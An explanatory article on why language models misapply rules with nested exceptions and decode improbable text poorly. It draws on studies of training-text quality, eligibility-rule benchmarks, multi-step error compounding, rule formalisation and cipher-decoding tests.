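# Why language models fail at rules and edge cases, and how the quality of their training text affects their reliability

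## What rules, edge cases and text quality mean for a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which ranges from reference works and official manuals to hastily written forum posts. The resulting models answer most everyday questions well, but they tend to state a rule correctly, apply it correctly to ordinary cases and then get an exception wrong. Careless training text is one plausible cause. Exceptions may also be rare in both careful and careless text, the rule may nest one condition inside another, and developers may grade models in a way that rewards a confident guess over an admission of doubt.

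### How a model learns to answer

A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 steps.

The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example "to be or not to …". If the model puts most of its probability on "the", the loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, is high. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make "the" less likely in that place and "be" more likely. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave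 to the token that came next, so it is about 4.6 if the model gave "be" 1% and about 0.1 if it gave "be" 90%. The target is always whatever the author wrote, and the procedure does not check whether it was true.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and on tasks that a program can grade. Some of this training produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter over an unchanged model.

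Lin also distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples people see. A developer can have the software draw tokens in proportion to their probabilities, always take the most probable one, or do something in between, usually by setting the temperature. At temperature 1 the software samples from the learned probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature falls towards zero it picks the most probable token more often. Lin argues that calling a model "the average of the internet" overlooks this distinction, because the model has learned rare continuations as well as common ones, and much of the bland style of its output comes from product choices about sampling and prompting.

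### Rules, exceptions and edge cases

Suppose a shop's rule is to refund any item that a customer returns within 30 days. Final-sale items are an exception, so the shop doesn't refund them. But if a final-sale item arrives faulty, the shop does refund it, which is an exception to the exception.

An edge case is an input that a rule covers but for which the rule's usual answer is wrong, because the input is rare or falls under an exception. A final-sale jacket that isn't faulty is an edge case of the 30-day rule, because most returned jackets qualify for a refund and this one doesn't. A faulty final-sale jacket is an edge case of the narrower final-sale rule, because that rule's usual answer is "no refund" and the right answer here is "refund". Someone who knows the final-sale rule but not its exception for faulty items would get this case wrong, even though someone who knows only the 30-day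 rule would get it right.

Averages hide this sort of mistake. Suppose that of 1,000 requests made within the 30 days, 940 are for ordinary items, 50 are for sound final-sale items and 10 are for faulty final-sale items. A clerk who always says "refund" is right 950 times. A clerk who knows only the first exception is right 990 times, which is a score of 99%, but is wrong about every faulty final-sale item.

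Much of what people write about such rules is also incomplete, though not false. A hastily written help page that promises refunds within 30 days but leaves out the final-sale exception gives the right answer for 950 of the 1,000 requests. For the other 50, it is worse than no page at all because it leads readers to the wrong answer.

### Why mixed sources give mixed answers

Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, has two published heights. Older sources give 1,622 metres. A 2016 survey measured it at 1,611, but some government websites kept publishing the older figure for years. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model whose token probabilities users could inspect, had learned both. When prompted for the height in metres, the model produced "1" and a comma, then assigned a probability of 75% to "611" and 24% to "622". The next most likely candidate, "613", had a probability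 of about 0.1%.

One can describe this as a mixture. Let q stand for a type of source, say careful or careless. Then

P(answer | prompt) = Σ over q of P(q | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, q)

The formula multiplies the probability that text like this prompt continues in the manner of a given type of source by the probability that such a source would give the answer, then adds up the results over the types. It adapts a formula from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which uses hidden "concepts" instead of source types. That paper assumes a model that fits its pretraining text exactly, which real models don't, so the formula is better read as a sketch of the mechanism than as a way to compute a real model's output.

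Here is an example with invented numbers. Careful sources are right 95% of the time and careless ones 60%. If the prompt gives careful sources a weight of 70% and careless ones 30%, a sampled answer is right with probability

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.845,

or 84.5%. If the weights move to 95% and 5%, the figure becomes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9325, or 93.25%. The model's knowledge of what each source would say hasn't changed. Only the weights have.

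The prompt is one of several things that can change how much a model draws on each kind of training text. In the theoretical account of *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023), the prompt's role is to reweight the components of the mixture. A question written like a textbook should therefore draw more on textbook-like text than the same question written like an argument in a comment thread.

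Training also teaches a model to give some kinds of text more weight than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote contradictory biographies of them, so that a newspaper-style text might give one birthplace and a novel-style text another. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, on both versions and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. It preferred the newspaper version in 63.9% of comparisons with the novel version and 60.7% of those with the social media version. It preferred correctly spelled text to poorly spelled text in 59.5%. To find the cause, they attached made-up source names to conflicting claims and varied how much other text in the training set agreed with each source. With equal support the model showed hardly any preference, but when one source agreed with the majority more often, the model favoured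 that source on new facts too. These are modest preferences in a small model, but they suggest that a model picks up outward signs of trustworthiness, and that the sign it learns is agreement with other text, which is a decent proxy for truth when most of the text is right.

Post-training probably shifts the formula's weights further. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as learning to simulate many kinds of author and character, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant, by reinforcing accurate answers and discouraging inaccurate ones. This partly resembles the formula's move from 70% and 30% to 95% and 5%. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and if post-training rewrites the network parameters that hold knowledge, as Lin stresses, it can also change what the model would say when imitating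 a given source.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A model that samples from a mixture of sources can't do better on average than the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence* for an idealised model whose sources all face the same questions and carry equal weight. The model's expected score is then the average of the sources' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them.

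Lowering the temperature, however, works like taking a majority vote among the sources. If the careless sources err in many different directions, their wrong answers split the remaining probability and the right answer is the most probable one. A model that always takes the most probable answer then gets it right every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models on the move records of human games, using only players below a chosen rating. With the temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated no higher than 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. A model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its players. The researchers' explanation is that stronger players vary less in their moves, which leaves less noise for a vote to remove. They did find lower diversity in that group's moves, though they could measure it only in positions that occur often.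 According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), the method works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated, a condition that matters a good deal for text on the web.

Errors don't cancel out when many sources make the same mistake. Many pages copied the superseded height of Mount Bartle Frere, so that number kept a probability of 24%. If hundreds of pages had each garbled the height differently, their errors would have barely affected the probabilities, as with "613".

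Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered and shared errors by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability the model gave to all the solutions that could have appeared. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50%.

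| Largest of the four main models (86 million parameters) | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability share of the correct solution | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Answers right when the model takes the most probable token each time | 52.8% | 35.5% |

The correct solution had a small advantage over random errors but none over the consistent false rule. In that case the model favored the correct solution in less than 50% of pairs, which Krestnikov attributes to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The result then depended on how often false solutions appeared in the text. When they made up 60% of it, the model assigned a higher probability to the false version in 72% of pairs, and when they made up 80%, it did so in 90%.

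This is a preprint by a single author, and he has withdrawn several claims from its first version, including his explanation of the effect. On his main set of problems, the advantage against random errors appeared only at the largest of the four sizes. Models did favor the truth over one false rule that was constructed differently, and he can't yet explain why. He makes no claims about commercial models. Still, the main contrast held in a different type of model with about 418 million parameters. It is also what one would expect from the training procedure, because a false rule that applies everywhere is as easy to predict as a true one.

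Sources are prone to making the same error on edge cases. For the sound final-sale jacket, suppose (the numbers are again invented) that careful sources give the right answer, "no refund", 95% of the time, while careless ones, most of which never mention the final sale, give it only 10% of the time. If careful sources have 70% of the weight and careless ones 30%, the right answer has a probability of 69.5%, and the model will give it at a low temperature. If the weights are 40% and 60%, that probability falls to 44%. Nearly all the rest goes to one wrong answer, "refund", so at a low temperature the model is wrong every time. This can happen even if no source meant to mislead anyone, because the careless ones left out the same clause.

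### What researchers mean by text quality

"Careful" and "careless" referred above to a known share of right answers. Researchers who label real text seldom know that share, and they have used "quality" to mean different things.

Some definitions of text quality take errors into account. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) defines a dataset's quality as one minus the share of it that is corrupted, so a dataset with 10% of its tokens corrupted has a quality of 90%. It adds that the right definition depends on the application. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) includes factual correctness, but only as one criterion alongside clarity of language, depth of knowledge and difficulty of content. Other definitions mostly leave out truth. *Meta-rater* (2025) lists earlier work that selected text by educational value, fluency or writing style. *CuraWeb* (2026) uses a language model to score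 documents from 0 to 3 on nine dimensions, including writing, coherence, educational value, reasoning and safety, but none is named for factual accuracy. Researchers working with social media have also used popularity, treating heavily shared posts as junk.

The choice matters especially for shared errors. A government page with an outdated height is coherent, correctly spelled and educational. A quality filter scores documents and removes those with low scores before pretraining. If the filter scored style, it would probably keep such a page, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that a model might then give the page extra weight.

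### Accuracy, consistency and reliability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, averaged over tasks. Consistency is how often repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome, right or wrong. Two assistants can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose one fails the same ten questions out of a hundred on every run, and another fails a different ten each time. Both are 90% accurate, but only the first is consistent. If the ten questions it fails are the exceptions to a rule, it gets those exceptions wrong on every run.

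The meaning of "consistency" also varies. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), tests whether an agent reaches the same correct outcome on every run, so its consistency measure includes accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, so an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent on it.

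Reliability requires more than either. A reliable system is right across repeated runs, rewordings of the question and rare inputs, and it gives some warning when an answer is doubtful. The mountain example shows that a model can score well without being reliable. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, gave the newer height in 494 of 500 runs. But when the prompt began with a sentence about having $1,622 in a bank account, the probability of "622", which belongs to the older height, rose from 0.7% to 67.9% at the crucial point. A bank balance carries no information about which sources are careful, so this was not a sensible reweighting of sources. The model had retained the older height, and an irrelevant number was enough to make it the likely answer. A user would have seen one height, stated confidently, with no sign of the other.

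Rabanser and colleagues measured several of these properties separately, including consistency, tolerance of rewording and faults, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose clearly over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little.

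## Eligibility rules with nested exceptions

A model may misjudge whether an item can be returned because it was never given the final-sale clause. Researchers can rule out that explanation by putting the whole rule and the facts of the case in the prompt. Models still get some of these cases wrong, often where one exception cancels another.

### A rule worked through

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". One rule comes from a fictional Spacecraft Crew Certification Act. Crew members must have at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but the exemption does not apply to orbital missions (C). An applicant therefore passes if A is true, or if B is true and C is false.

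Each of the three conditions can be true or false, which makes eight cases. For each case, the table compares the right answer with the answers of two readers who stopped reading too early.

| Applicant | Right answer | Reader who knows only A | Reader who knows A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-ready, any age, any mission (four cases) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Not flight-ready, under 60, not orbital | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
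| Not flight-ready, under 60, orbital | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Not flight-ready, 60 or over, not orbital | Pass | **Refuse** | Pass |
| Not flight-ready, 60 or over, orbital | Refuse | Refuse | **Pass** |

Both readers get seven of the eight cases right. The one who reads one level further wrongly approves one applicant, while the other wrongly refuses a different one.

The Act then adds one more level. Anyone with 1,000 or more flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission (D), so the full condition is

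pass = A or (B and not C) or D

There are now sixteen combinations, and a reader who misses D gets three of them wrong. In each of the three, the person is experienced, has no licence, and is under 60, bound for orbit, or both. The reader wrongly refuses them all, so an auditor who checked only for wrongful approvals would find no errors.

### The scores in March 2026

Simpson and colleagues wrote 225 scenarios in four domains. Two domains cover requirements for British citizenship, with 56 scenarios on knowledge of life in the UK and 43 on English. The other two are the spacecraft Act, with 68 scenarios, and a construction insurance policy, with 58. The policy is also invented, but its wording follows clauses used in the London market. Its exclusion for defective work has five successive levels of exception. The researchers gave each model the full text of the rules and the applicant's details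 as a list of fields, and asked whether the applicant was eligible. Each model answered every scenario three times, and the majority answer counted.

All three authors work for Aethis, a company whose product is the rule engine that the paper compares with the models. They have published the scenarios and the test program, so others can check the figures.

On the citizenship rules, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made no mistakes in 99 scenarios. On the spacecraft rules, GPT-5.4 was again right every time, but Opus got 61 of 68 right and Sonnet 62. All their errors were wrongful refusals. Both Claude models refused a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. Opus also refused a 60-year-old with 999 hours and a licence who was bound for orbit. This applicant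 met the ordinary requirement and needed no exemption, but Opus seems to have applied the orbital limit on the age exemption without going back to check that requirement.

The team then ran each of Opus's seven failed scenarios ten more times, with a little randomness in the sampling. None of the 70 answers was correct. If every run had the same chance of success, that chance is unlikely to be above about 4%. Another table in the paper lists one correct answer in three runs for a 25-year-old veteran pilot, so the failures may not have been that uniform. Opus was consistently wrong on these scenarios, so a majority vote over many runs would not have helped.

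These figures don't estimate how often a model would err on ordinary applications, because the team wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed and chose them to be hard. The Act didn't exist before the test, so the models couldn't have learned a garbled version of it from a web page. They may still have learned a more general habit from training text, such as expecting a person without a licence to be refused.

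A prompt meant to fix this fault lowered Opus's score from 61 to 44. The prompt included an instruction to evaluate each exemption independently and a warning about chains of exceptions. Wrongful refusals fell from 7 to 4, but wrongful approvals rose from 0 to 20. For example, Opus approved people with 499 flight hours and people whose age exemption was cancelled by the orbital limit. The prompt seems to have made Opus more likely to grant exemptions but not much better at identifying which ones applied. However, this was only one prompt, and GPT-5.4 lost just one scenario with it, so a better prompt may exist.

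### Same name, different scores

Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests in April, using what they describe as the same prompt, test program and model names.

| Model and rules | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 (16 scenarios were new) |

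Most of the failures that had seemed consistent in March were gone. Chance probably doesn't explain the change in Opus's results, since its seven failures had just recurred through 70 reruns, but it could easily account for Sonnet's two extra errors. The authors conclude from the scores that the providers changed the models without announcing it, but they have no direct evidence of what changed.

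A testing error is harder to dismiss because the team had already found two. An early version of the paper gave GPT-5.3 3 out of 11 on a set of insurance scenarios, but the test program had been cutting off some answers, and the corrected score was 7. The team also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 scored only 7 out of 11 on this set with brief reasoning. A careful rerun gave 11 out of 11, and no saved script reproduced the original figure. The paper reports both problems. Scores like these should be reported with a date as well as a model name. OpenAI has since retired the name GPT-5.3, so nobody can repeat that test.

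Because models had nearly solved the old scenarios, the team wrote 20 harder ones about the insurance policy. Opus 4.7 got 18 right, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at its default setting each got 19, and GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort got all 20. All the others wrongly approved the same claim on a £200 million project, for damage builders did to reach a defective part. The policy restores cover for such damage on large projects, but an earlier condition blocked this claim. GPT-5.4 answered immediately at its default setting but wrote out some reasoning first at low effort, which suggests that reasoning helps. But this evidence comes from a single scenario, and no insurance specialist has checked the expected answers.

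Unannounced changes to a model matter most where the law requires consistent performance. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep it consistent throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and how the provider measured them. High-risk uses include certain migration, asylum and visa decisions made by or on behalf of public authorities. These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Simpson and colleagues argue that a model whose accuracy can shift without notice is incompatible with the checks that the Act requires. That seems too strong, because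 the Act sets no fixed score and a firm could repeat its tests on a schedule or use a frozen version of a model where the provider guarantees one. But a single test before launch would be weak evidence of consistency over a system's lifecycle.

### Exceptions among other kinds of rule

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared exceptions with other complications. The researchers took 200 simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, and complicated each one in five rounds. For example, a contract rule that an assignment needs consent might gain an exception for assignments to an affiliate, or a conflicting rule, or a constraint that nothing may override. The finished rules average 71 words. The researchers then built 96 scenarios, each depending on five of the rules, and gave 11 models the scenario, a question and a pool of 200 rules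 to choose from.

No model averaged much above 50 out of 100. GPT-5.5 scored 53.8 when all five rules came from the same type of source, and Opus 4.6 scored 50.3 when the sources were mixed. Exceptions were the hardest of the six kinds of complication. Models correctly applied the rule in 34.6% of cases involving an exception, compared with 42.7% for conflicts, the easiest kind. The gap is modest, and a rule also counted as failed if the model never picked it from the pool.

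Other results from the same test suggest that exceptions are hard for models, but that carrying a conclusion from one rule to the next is harder. Questions that depended on a special case got the highest average score of the seven question types. Models earned 30% of the marks for handling exceptions and conflicts, but only 14% of the marks for following the chain of dependencies between rules. The size of the pool doesn't explain all the errors either, since about two thirds of the answers that cited all five relevant rules still applied at least one cited rule wrongly.

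The test probably understates what current models can do, because Yu and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever they could. DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated the scenarios, and a smaller model from the same company graded the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the 11 models tested, but it scored only 35 and 28, so it gained no obvious advantage. On samples of answers, the automatic grades correlated with human grades at between 0.76 and 0.84, while two human graders correlated with each other at 0.94 or above. The automatic grades are good enough to rank models, but the exact scores deserve less weight.

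### Do errors grow with the number of steps?

A common explanation for such failures is that errors build up as a task combines more steps. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) argues this, reporting that models did worse on deeper tasks even when they could manage each step alone. If a model gets each step right with probability p, makes independent errors and never corrects one, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. When p is 95%, that is 77% for five steps, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty.

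Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reasoning models, which write out their steps and can check them, only partly avoid this problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, where the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 collapsed at eight discs when it always took the most probable token. But the shortest solution for eight discs has 255 moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure. A model that got 99.7% of moves right would solve only about half of such puzzles. A small decline in the accuracy of each move can therefore cause a sudden collapse in the score.

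Newer models decline more gradually. *CodeWalk* (2026) tested whether models could work out how a program's running time grows with its input, using programs with one to ten chained stages. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 68.8% with one stage to 35.0% with ten, and Kimi K3 from 63.8% to 38.8%. If each stage had been an independent test as hard as the one-stage problem, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 2% on ten stages. It actually lost roughly 7% of its remaining accuracy with each added stage. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, dropped from 53.8% to 3.8% with a second stage, mostly because it ran out of time. *CombEval* (2026) found that accuracy on counting problems also fell with each added level of nesting, from one operation to four, though models such as GPT-5.5 declined less than others.

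The assumption of a constant p may be wrong. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), models received the correct beginning of a hidden formula and had to supply the next term. Their accuracy on that single step fell sharply with its depth in the formula, even though they had made no earlier mistakes that could carry over.

Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than depth. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested models on chains of facts after checking that they knew each fact reliably. Changing the task's structure while keeping the number of steps fixed moved the failure rate by up to 66 percentage points. Two models with practically the same knowledge but different post-training also differed greatly in how well they combined facts, even on the shortest chains.

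None of these five tests uses exceptions, though the results of Yu and colleagues are consistent with the hypothesis. The average score was 68 for scenarios whose longest chain had two steps, 40 for three and 31 for four. The spacecraft failures fit the hypothesis less well. The Act requires only a handful of steps, and if Opus had been making independent errors, some of its 70 reruns would almost certainly have been correct. The result is better explained by Opus misreading one clause the same way each time. More levels could still matter, because each one adds another clause to misread and another place where the error can go unnoticed.

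### Letting a program apply the rule

One remedy is to have a language model translate the rules into a formal program, and then have an ordinary deterministic program apply them to each case. Sergot and colleagues had already written the British Nationality Act as a logic program by hand in 1986. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) explains that Catala, a more recent programming language for tax law, is built around general rules that exceptions override, and that it makes the drafter state which rule takes priority where two might conflict.

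Once someone has written the spacecraft rule as "A or (B and not C) or D", a computer evaluates it the same way every time, without dropping D, and an update to a language model doesn't change the answer. The engine that Simpson and colleagues describe works this way, and it scored 225 out of 225. But people had written its rules for this test, and the same rules served as the answer key. The score therefore shows that the engine executes rules faithfully, but it doesn't measure whether a model can draft them.

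A model drafting the rule could make the same mistake that Opus appears to have made, and treat the exemption for experienced pilots as only restoring the age exemption. The draft would then read "A or (B and (not C or D))", and the program would refuse every unlicensed 25-year-old with 1,500 hours. This is still an improvement, because a lawyer can read the formula, and a single test case of a young, experienced pilot would expose the error before anyone used the system.

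How well models turn rules into programs varies a great deal. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deliberately hard cases. It gave them the text of the relevant rules and had them either answer directly or write a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. OpenAI's o3 got 37.8% of airline baggage fees right when it answered directly and 90.8% when it wrote programs after seeing worked examples. Without the examples, its programs got only 18.5% right. On yes-or-no questions about US tax law, it scored 59.5 when it answered directly and 29.5 when it wrote programs with examples, on a measure that weights the two answers equally. The tax set has only 30 questions, so the tax scores are rough, and the models date from 2025. More reasoning effort didn't consistently help.

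Dou and colleagues also sorted the errors in cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the largest share came from applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as a mistaken filing status. A solver can't catch either kind of error because the program still runs. Some bad drafts fail to run, which gives a warning that a confident wrong answer doesn't.

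A deeper difficulty is that legal text leaves assumptions unstated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic and decide whether a given statement followed. One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer might conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but strictly that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. Whoever translates the clause has to decide whether to add that assumption. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of such judgements, and models sometimes added obligations that the contract didn't contain.

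Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% when it judged its own logical translations and 74.5% when a solver ran them. The solver is still worth running despite the lower score. Wang and colleagues asked the models to report what the solver would give, and every model sometimes reported a result that the solver didn't produce. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding programs that never worked. Anyone relying on this method should therefore check that the program ran.

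The best evidence for the full arrangement again comes from Simpson and colleagues, who applied it to 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks that they didn't design. Models drafted the rules from the task descriptions, Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts of each case, and the engine combined them. This method correctly judged whether evidence counted as hearsay, which depends on several conditions at once, in 45 of 47 cases, compared with 35 for Sonnet alone. But the team had picked that task and two others because they suited the engine, and had seen the test cases while tuning it. On six tasks drawn at random, most of which involve classifying a single clause, the engine's lead over Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 was small enough to be due to chance. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was large, but came mostly from the format of the prompt. GPT-5.4's score on one task rose from 53.9% to 92.9% when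 the team removed the worked examples from the prompt.

One would expect that pattern if the engine's advantage lies in combining conditions, but it doesn't settle whether the drafted rules are sound. Simpson and colleagues test the rules against cases written by specialists, but those tests catch only mistakes someone thought to look for. No independent lawyer has yet compared the rules with the law.

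## Ciphers and other exact procedures with unlikely answers

A shift cipher has one short rule and no exceptions, so it gives a model less to misread than a rule with nested exceptions does. Language models can usually explain how the cipher works, but they decode ordinary sentences much better than strange ones, even though the procedure is the same for both.

To write in a shift cipher, you replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. To decode the message, you move each letter back by the same number. The best-known version today is rot-13, which uses a shift of 13. Here is how to decode "bjy":

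- b is the 2nd letter. Thirteen places back, wrapping round past a, is the 15th letter, o.
- j is the 10th letter. Thirteen places back is the 23rd letter, w.
- y is the 25th letter. Thirteen places back is the 12th letter, l.

In a 2023 test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence that ended with "a bridge of their owl". It wrote "a bridge of their own". "Owl" was correct regardless of how often people write about owls. If the last letter of the coded text had been a instead of y, the answer would have been "own", a far more common word.

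### Why a likely word can beat the right one

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this sort of error from the way developers train language models. A model trained to predict text has to find the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded letters. The second measures how probable that answer is before the letters are considered. For a model that decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every candidate except the right one, so the second wouldn't matter. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so several candidates remain possible and the second factor helps decide between them.

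Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's reading of the letters "bjy" favours "owl" over "own" by 9 to 1, and that "own" is 50 times as common as "owl" in that position. Together, these give odds of 50 to 9 in favour of "own", or a probability of about 85%. A model that always takes the most probable answer would write "own" every time. It would write "owl" only if its reading of the letters favoured "owl" by more than 50 to 1.

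The same imperfect reading would look excellent on an ordinary sentence. If the coded word really were "own", the letters and the word's frequency would both favour it, and the odds would be 450 to 1. A test of ordinary sentences would therefore rarely reveal the weakness.

McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it carried out this multiplication, though they don't claim that a model actually does so. They predict that improbable answers will be harder for a model than probable ones, but not impossible.

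### GPT-4 on probable and improbable sentences

The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a short program could do perfectly. For the cipher task, they took 100 sentences from a news site as probable answers. They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones that still fitted the grammar, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. They encoded all three sets in rot-13. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

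Shuffled sentences are an extreme case, so the team also changed a single word in each news sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling. Both models wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others", "chanted" into "changed", and "beige" in "beige responsibility" into "big". This is the most direct evidence for the theory, because it predicted which wrong answers the models would give, as well as their poor performance.

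If a model can barely decode the letters, its answer should depend almost entirely on how probable the text is in general. GPT-4 nearly always failed to decode ciphers with a shift of 10, and many of its answers were famous sayings. For a sentence about a professor who founded a university and a newspaper, it produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Its answers for this shift were on average 68 single-character edits away from the correct text, compared with about 3 for rot-13.

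Other tasks showed the same tendency to varying degrees. When GPT-4 had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a natural sentence and 53% if it was a shuffled one. For translating Pig Latin into English, the figures were 83% and 28%. When it had to form a word from the first letters of other words, it succeeded 76% of the time if the word was common and 67% if it was rare. GPT-4 also counted more accurately when the correct total was a number people write often. In one example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 for a string of 29.

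### Common and rare versions of the same task

A model should also do better at procedures it has seen more often. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of tasks that are about equally complex but differ in how often they appear on the web.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from other words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
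| Convert a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Encode in Pig Latin | Usual ending, "-ay" | 39% | Invented ending, "-uv" | 13% |

The common number task is converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Difficulty can't explain the cipher results, because GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3 but almost always failed with a shift of 2. Each prompt gave the shift and an example, so GPT-4 didn't have to guess the rule. Sorting numbers provides a useful check because web pages mention ascending and descending order at fairly similar rates, whereas they mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

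The researchers couldn't count examples in OpenAI's training text, so they counted them in a public collection of web pages. How often a shift appears there doesn't perfectly match how well GPT-4 handled it. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the collection, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. One possible reason is that rot-13 appears mostly on forums, where people use it to hide puzzle hints, while the other two appear mostly in explanations of ciphers. OpenAI's training text may have contained a different mix of forum posts and explanations.

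Researchers can also look for a model's preferences without giving it a real message. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small open models random strings of letters and measured the probability each model assigned to every possible shift. A random string gives no reason to prefer one shift to another, but all three models had clear preferences. Gemma 3 4B put much of its probability on a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues tentatively connect with Julius Caesar's habit of using a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. The test doesn't separate a preference for a particular cipher from a preference for writing a particular number, but it shows that a model can favour some answers before it has any evidence.

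Removing bad documents from the training text would leave this cause of error largely in place. Text without mistakes would still contain "own" far more often than "owl", and careful authors often use Caesar's shift as their example when they explain ciphers.

### How much of the effect remained in o1

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an early model trained to reason, which OpenAI released in September 2024. On the cipher, o1 scored 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but at least as sensitive to probability, with a gap of 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

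For o1, the difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, it scored 100% when it formed words from first letters and 99.9% when it used second letters. But scores that close to 100% can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well for probable sentences, but did better with 13 for less probable ones. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was almost the same. The other three pairs of tasks showed no such difference.

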